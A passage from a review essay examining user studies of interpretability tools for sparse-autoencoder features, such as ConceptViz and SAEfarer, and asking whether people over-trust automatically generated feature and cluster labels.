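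Each cluster on the map has a label made of five words. The tool scores every word that occurs in the cluster's feature labels by

(word's share of all words in the cluster) × log(number of clusters ÷ number of clusters containing the word)

A word that occurs in every cluster, as "references" probably does, scores zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. With 30 clusters, a word that makes up 5% of a cluster's text and occurs in three clusters scores 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12. The result reflects how GPT-4o-mini worded the feature labels in that part of the map.

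Unlike most maps, ConceptViz gives users three ways to check a label. A grid of text passages ranks each passage by how strongly the feature fires on it and by how close its meaning is to the label. If the label is good, the passages lie near the diagonal. For feature 5,021, the invented "bread baking" feature, a passage about drying paint could lie far from the diagonal. Users can also type in their own text to see how strongly the feature fires on each token, or steer the model with the feature at several strengths and compare the results.

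Li and colleagues give a rare account of someone relying on cluster labels, in a session where an expert used these checks to explore superheroes. The expert had found a good feature, number 6610, and looked for others that fire on "Superman" and "Batman". Three came up in clusters labelled technical, medical and scientific. According to the account, these labels immediately suggested that the features might not represent superheroes coherently. This was true of feature 12945, the one from the first section whose strongest passages had nothing in common. But feature 9638, apparently another of the three, responded to heroic films and entertainment franchises. The expert looked at it only because it was close to 6610 on the map.

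If that reading of the account is correct, the cluster label was a poor guide, and the dot's position made up for it. A user who relied on the label alone would have missed a relevant feature without holding a false belief about it. The checks can also leave a user too confident. Feature 9638 fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or the Chinese folk hero Sun Wukong, and the expert concluded that it is specific to characters from entertainment franchises. The expert may well be right, but a handful of typed examples is weak evidence.

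The formal study had 12 participants, all computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. Three had worked on explainability. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a topic of their choice. They then rated the tool on a five-point scale and gave interviews.

The average ratings for the ten questions ranged from 4.33 to 4.67. The map scored 4.50, the view for testing one's own text 4.42, and the steering view 4.58. All participants said they would use the tool again.

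Li and colleagues did not plant any wrong labels, and their results do not show whether the students picked good features for "negative emotions". It is also unclear whether the students would have checked labels unprompted, because they had just learned how to use the checks and the instructions for the second task were to discover and validate at least one feature. The study does not measure whether labels are wrong or whether people believe them, which are the two usual worries about labels.

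Some of the interview comments are more informative than the ratings. One participant valued the passages where a feature's activation and its label disagree, so at least one person was looking for label errors. Another praised the map for clearly dividing different areas of concepts. But the clustering method returns groups whatever the features are like, and the tool colours them to look distinct, so the clear divisions this participant saw may have come from the software rather than the features.

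A third was unhappy that features relevant to the query were not always well separated from irrelevant ones, and suggested that the layout take the query into account. This would make the map easier to use, but it would also make the labels look more reliable than they are. For example, a query about baking would bring together all the features whose labels mention baking, including feature 5,021.

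### Exploring and steering features without a map

Participants in a second study had no feature labels. They used SAEfarer, a tool for examining models that sort texts into categories, which Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Users work out what a feature responds to by reading snippets of text on which it fires. The example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology, and its SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which can fire on each token. Users can rank the features by how closely they are connected with a particular mistake. For instance, they can look for features that fire mostly on technology articles that the model classifies as business news.

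Five Ph.D. students who work on interpretability or explainability tried the tool in two-hour video calls. They first answered practice questions to check that they could read the charts, then explored the news model for 30 minutes. Their scores on a standard usability questionnaire were 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75 out of 100. The average of 79 counts as "Good" on the usual scale.

The SAEfarer study shows how hard it can be to check what a feature responds to, even for people who know the subject. The students wanted to see whole articles because the snippets were often too short to make sense of. Pasting a snippet into the box for testing text could also give different activations from the original, because words outside the snippet had influenced the original activations. Some features had no clear interpretation or behaved in ways that were hard to reproduce. One student thought the tool would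 be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". SAEfarer has no map or automatic labels, so the study couldn't have found over-trust in either.

A check can therefore fail even when the label is right. For example, a user who pastes half a sentence about dough into a test box and gets no response might wrongly reject a label about baking. Studies of over-trust should count such rejections as errors too.

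By default, SAEfarer shows the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, so its users, like a labelling model, can interpret the feature too narrowly. Kerrigan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires most strongly on passages about nuclear weapons, but fires more weakly on passages that seem to be about international conflict in general.

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, a 2025 design paper, describes a steering interface for people who, unlike the students, don't know what an SAE is. The interface uses Goodfire's features for Llama 3.1 8B. User testing suggested that the most valuable use for lay people is giving a model a persona for a particular purpose, so the designers built the interface around that. It has simplified controls and shows responses side by side so that users can see what steering changed.

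The designers tested how best to represent features, how to give people a feel for steering, and how to help them get started. An interface could do well on all three while its users failed to notice wrong labels. The side-by-side responses should help users notice when a feature doesn't have the effect its label describes, but they are less likely to reveal that it also does something else. Somebody who turns up a "friendly" feature and gets friendlier answers has little reason to test whether the persona has also become less accurate.

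### Predicting activations from one's own label

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, come closer to the standard because they compared people's predictions with what features do. However, they studied images rather than text. They took two features from an SAE trained on photographs of birds, one that responds to tree branches and one that responds to water.

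Each participant saw five photographs that strongly activate a feature, each divided into a grid of 16 squares, with the activation in each square marked as low, medium or high. The participant described what the feature responds to, then predicted the activation in every square of ten new photographs, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real values, as in simulation scoring for text. Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and excluded five whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, leaving 16.

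Gemma, Google's open language model, did the same task using written captions of the squares.

| Feature | Participants' average score | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Most of the participants had correctly identified branches and water, so they knew roughly what the feature responded to. Their main problem was that they could not tell from this how strongly it would fire in a given square. Map users may have the same problem even when a label is correct.

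The participants also tended to expect activity where there was none. In 6 of the 20 photographs, the correct answer was the lowest value in every square. Gemma recognised four of these. The seven participants who did better had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. The other nine must have marked some activity in at least two of the six. This looks like the human equivalent of an overly broad label. However, the lowest value stood for "low" activation, so some of those squares may have contained a little activity.

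These numbers can't be assumed to hold for text. A person can see at a glance whether a photograph contains water, while a text feature may depend on a word several sentences earlier. The study used only two features, both easy to name, and dropping the people with the vaguest descriptions probably raised the average. The participants also worked from labels they had written themselves. Testing whether people apply a machine's label as broadly as their own would require an experiment in which some people receive the label and others write it.

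### Experts who can test what they read

One reply to worries about over-trust is that the people who use feature maps are mostly researchers, and researchers check. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *From Attribution to Action*. They interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while the participants looked for the causes of two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Words written on a picture made the model misidentify what was in it, and replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted its prediction of the person's job towards a lower-status one.

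In the first part of each task, participants could see which SAE features had contributed most to the wrong answer, each with a short description and example images. They then got a slider that could switch a feature off or double its activation.

Before they had the slider, two of the eight participants said they strongly trusted the explanations because these seemed plausible. One said the explanation was "very consistent with what I saw and with the prediction". Once they had the slider, six based their trust on how the model responded when they changed a feature, which was better evidence than plausibility. Seven found the example images valuable, and four called the written descriptions confusing.

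The study still can't show that experts would check without being prompted, because the session was built around the slider. Everyone received the slider after the descriptions, and Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain part of the change. They also planted no wrong descriptions, so we don't know whether the participants would have caught one.

The participants' success is also weaker evidence than it seems. All eight corrected both faults, but one fixed the first by trying different changes until the fourth attempt worked, without having recognised the problem or found the feature responsible. A user can therefore correct an answer without knowing what a feature responds to. Suppose a feature described as "written text" really responds to any sharp, high-contrast edge. Switching it off might still correct the answer for the picture with words on it, and the user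 would think this confirmed the description.

One participant called a successful fix "a proof for the hypothesis", but five of the eight volunteered that there were limits to what they could conclude, and one wanted to see results on a full test set. However, only one participant understood what the slider did, and several thought it changed the model's weights.

A researcher is in much the same position if she turns down the features labeled "bread baking" in a language model and tests the change only on questions about bread. Testing protects her from labels that are plainly wrong, but much less from labels that are right only in the cases she thinks to try.

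### Readers who cannot check

Lay users are less able to guard against misleading labels. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people recruited online to write instructions for a chatbot that offers emotional support. Forty-two of them saw scores for 16 traits, such as "empathetic", "sycophantic" and "truthful", before they started chatting. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

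Karny and colleagues computed the scores without an SAE. For each trait, they had a small Llama model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. They took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the direction for the trait. The score measures how far the activations point in that direction at the end of the user's instructions. For the user, reading a score is still like reading a feature label, because she sees an ordinary word attached to a direction in the model that she cannot inspect.

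People who saw the scores reported more trust in their chatbot, averaging 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 for those who didn't (p = 0.042). They rated the display as very helpful (5.98) and wanted to use it again (6.05). But they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

The evidence that the display increased trust is weak, although more trust without any sign of better understanding is what we would expect if labels caused over-trust. Karny and colleagues also measured trust before anyone saw the display, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The group that saw the scores had started out slightly more trusting. The difference in final trust is also the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers.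 If the ten comparisons were independent and none reflected a real effect, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

Even if the display did raise trust, the extra trust may have been deserved. Karny and colleagues tested the scores on instructions written to express each trait at one of five levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the score for empathy, formality and three other traits, but only 34% for hallucination. The website displayed the more and less accurate scores in the same way, so the study could have tested whether people relied on the hallucination score as much as on the empathy score, but the questionnaire had only a single question about trust in the chatbot as a whole.

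Karny and colleagues also report that people misjudged 11 of 15 traits, usually by expecting their chatbot to be more empathetic, honest or encouraging than it was. They treat the displayed score as the truth, but when a person disagrees with a weak score, the score could be wrong. A study of feature labels would have the same problem if it treated the labels as the truth, so it would need to compare both the user's judgements and the labels with the feature's activations.

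One participant who had asked for truth and honesty saw from the scores that the chatbot did not prioritise them, and then received false information from it, so this participant would have been wrong to ignore the label.

### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies whether feature or cluster labels are correct and records what users decide, although one could easily exist under another name. The closest design comes from research on other kinds of explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people saw explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct.

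Participants used the explanations to predict the decisions of a simulated AI that sorts artificial time series. The explanations resembled the common kind that highlights which parts of the input mattered. The researchers had built the AI's rule, so they knew exactly how accurate each explanation was.

When the explanations were less accurate, fewer people predicted the AI's decisions well, but accuracy did not fall by the same amount for everyone. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants scored well above chance. Some predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. People's ratings of themselves or the explanations matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

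The last finding matters most for feature maps, though it comes from an exploratory analysis. If it holds for labels, high ratings for a tool like ConceptViz indicate real understanding only when its labels are right, so researchers can't use the ratings to judge how good the labels are.

Differences between groups of users also matter, and an average over all users can hide them. For example, if 70% of a map's labels are right, half the users might work around the errors while the other half make no progress, rather than all of them being somewhat misled.

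The researchers chose artificial data so that participants could not use what they already knew, whereas users of a feature map can. Someone who reads the label "bread baking" can look at the passages and will notice if they are all about football. Background knowledge should protect her from absurd labels, but it may make her more likely to accept plausible but wrong ones, because a label that fits her expectations gives her no reason to look further.

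Wrong explanations in words are closer to feature labels. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 25 people per condition judged whether a language model's answers were correct. They accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was very high in one explanation condition and lowest when people saw an answer's merits and demerits together.

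A feature label shown with its top-activating examples resembles a one-sided argument, because a language model wrote the label to fit those examples, and they will nearly always appear to support it. The equivalent of showing an answer's demerits would be to show passages where the label and the feature disagree, as the ConceptViz grid does. For feature 5,021, adding a line about drying paint to the bread recipes would probably help users more than adding another recipe. The comparison is loose, though, because an answer is usually right or wrong, while a label can be right about most of what a feature does.

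In a third study, *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç et al. (2026) showed people explanations of what a vision model had seen and asked them to identify the object. Four people judged each of 50 images. Bilgiç et al. recorded accuracy, confidence and trust for the same judgements, so it is possible to identify people who were confident but wrong. Participants could also answer "None of them". A study of labels needs this option too, because without it, a participant who suspects that a feature has no clear meaning has to choose one anyway.

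### What checking leaves out

These studies make it plausible that some people accept wrong feature labels, particularly when they cannot test them, but the studies provide no estimate of how often this happens. Most people who saw wrong explanations were not experts, and most of the experts saw explanations that nobody had deliberately made wrong. No study measured whether people assume two features are similar because their dots are close together on a map, or whether they would change their minds after seeing the distance between the features in the original space.

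The best reason to expect less over-trust on feature maps than in studies of the general public is that experts tend to check labels. Researchers usually read the text that activates a feature before they publish a claim about it or use it to steer a model. ConceptViz makes this easy, and the engineers in the study by Labarta and colleagues seemed to prefer it.

Experts can only check the features they open. At two minutes each, reading the examples for all 16,384 features on a map would take about 546 hours. A user might open 50 and skip the rest because of their labels or their cluster's label. If a label wrongly makes a feature seem irrelevant, she skips it and never sees the evidence against the label, whereas she has a good chance of discovering the opposite mistake because she opens the feature.

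Like the loss of neighbours in a projection, this matters most to someone who wants to find every feature on a topic. She could miss several even if every feature she opened had a label that passed her checks. Because of a cluster label, she can skip hundreds of features at once.

An experiment could detect this kind of error only by letting people search a whole map for a topic and counting the relevant features they never opened. Showing people one feature at a time and asking whether its label is right would not detect it. On a map like the invented one, somebody looking for all of a model's features about paint and glue would have no reason to look inside the "Food and cooking" cluster.
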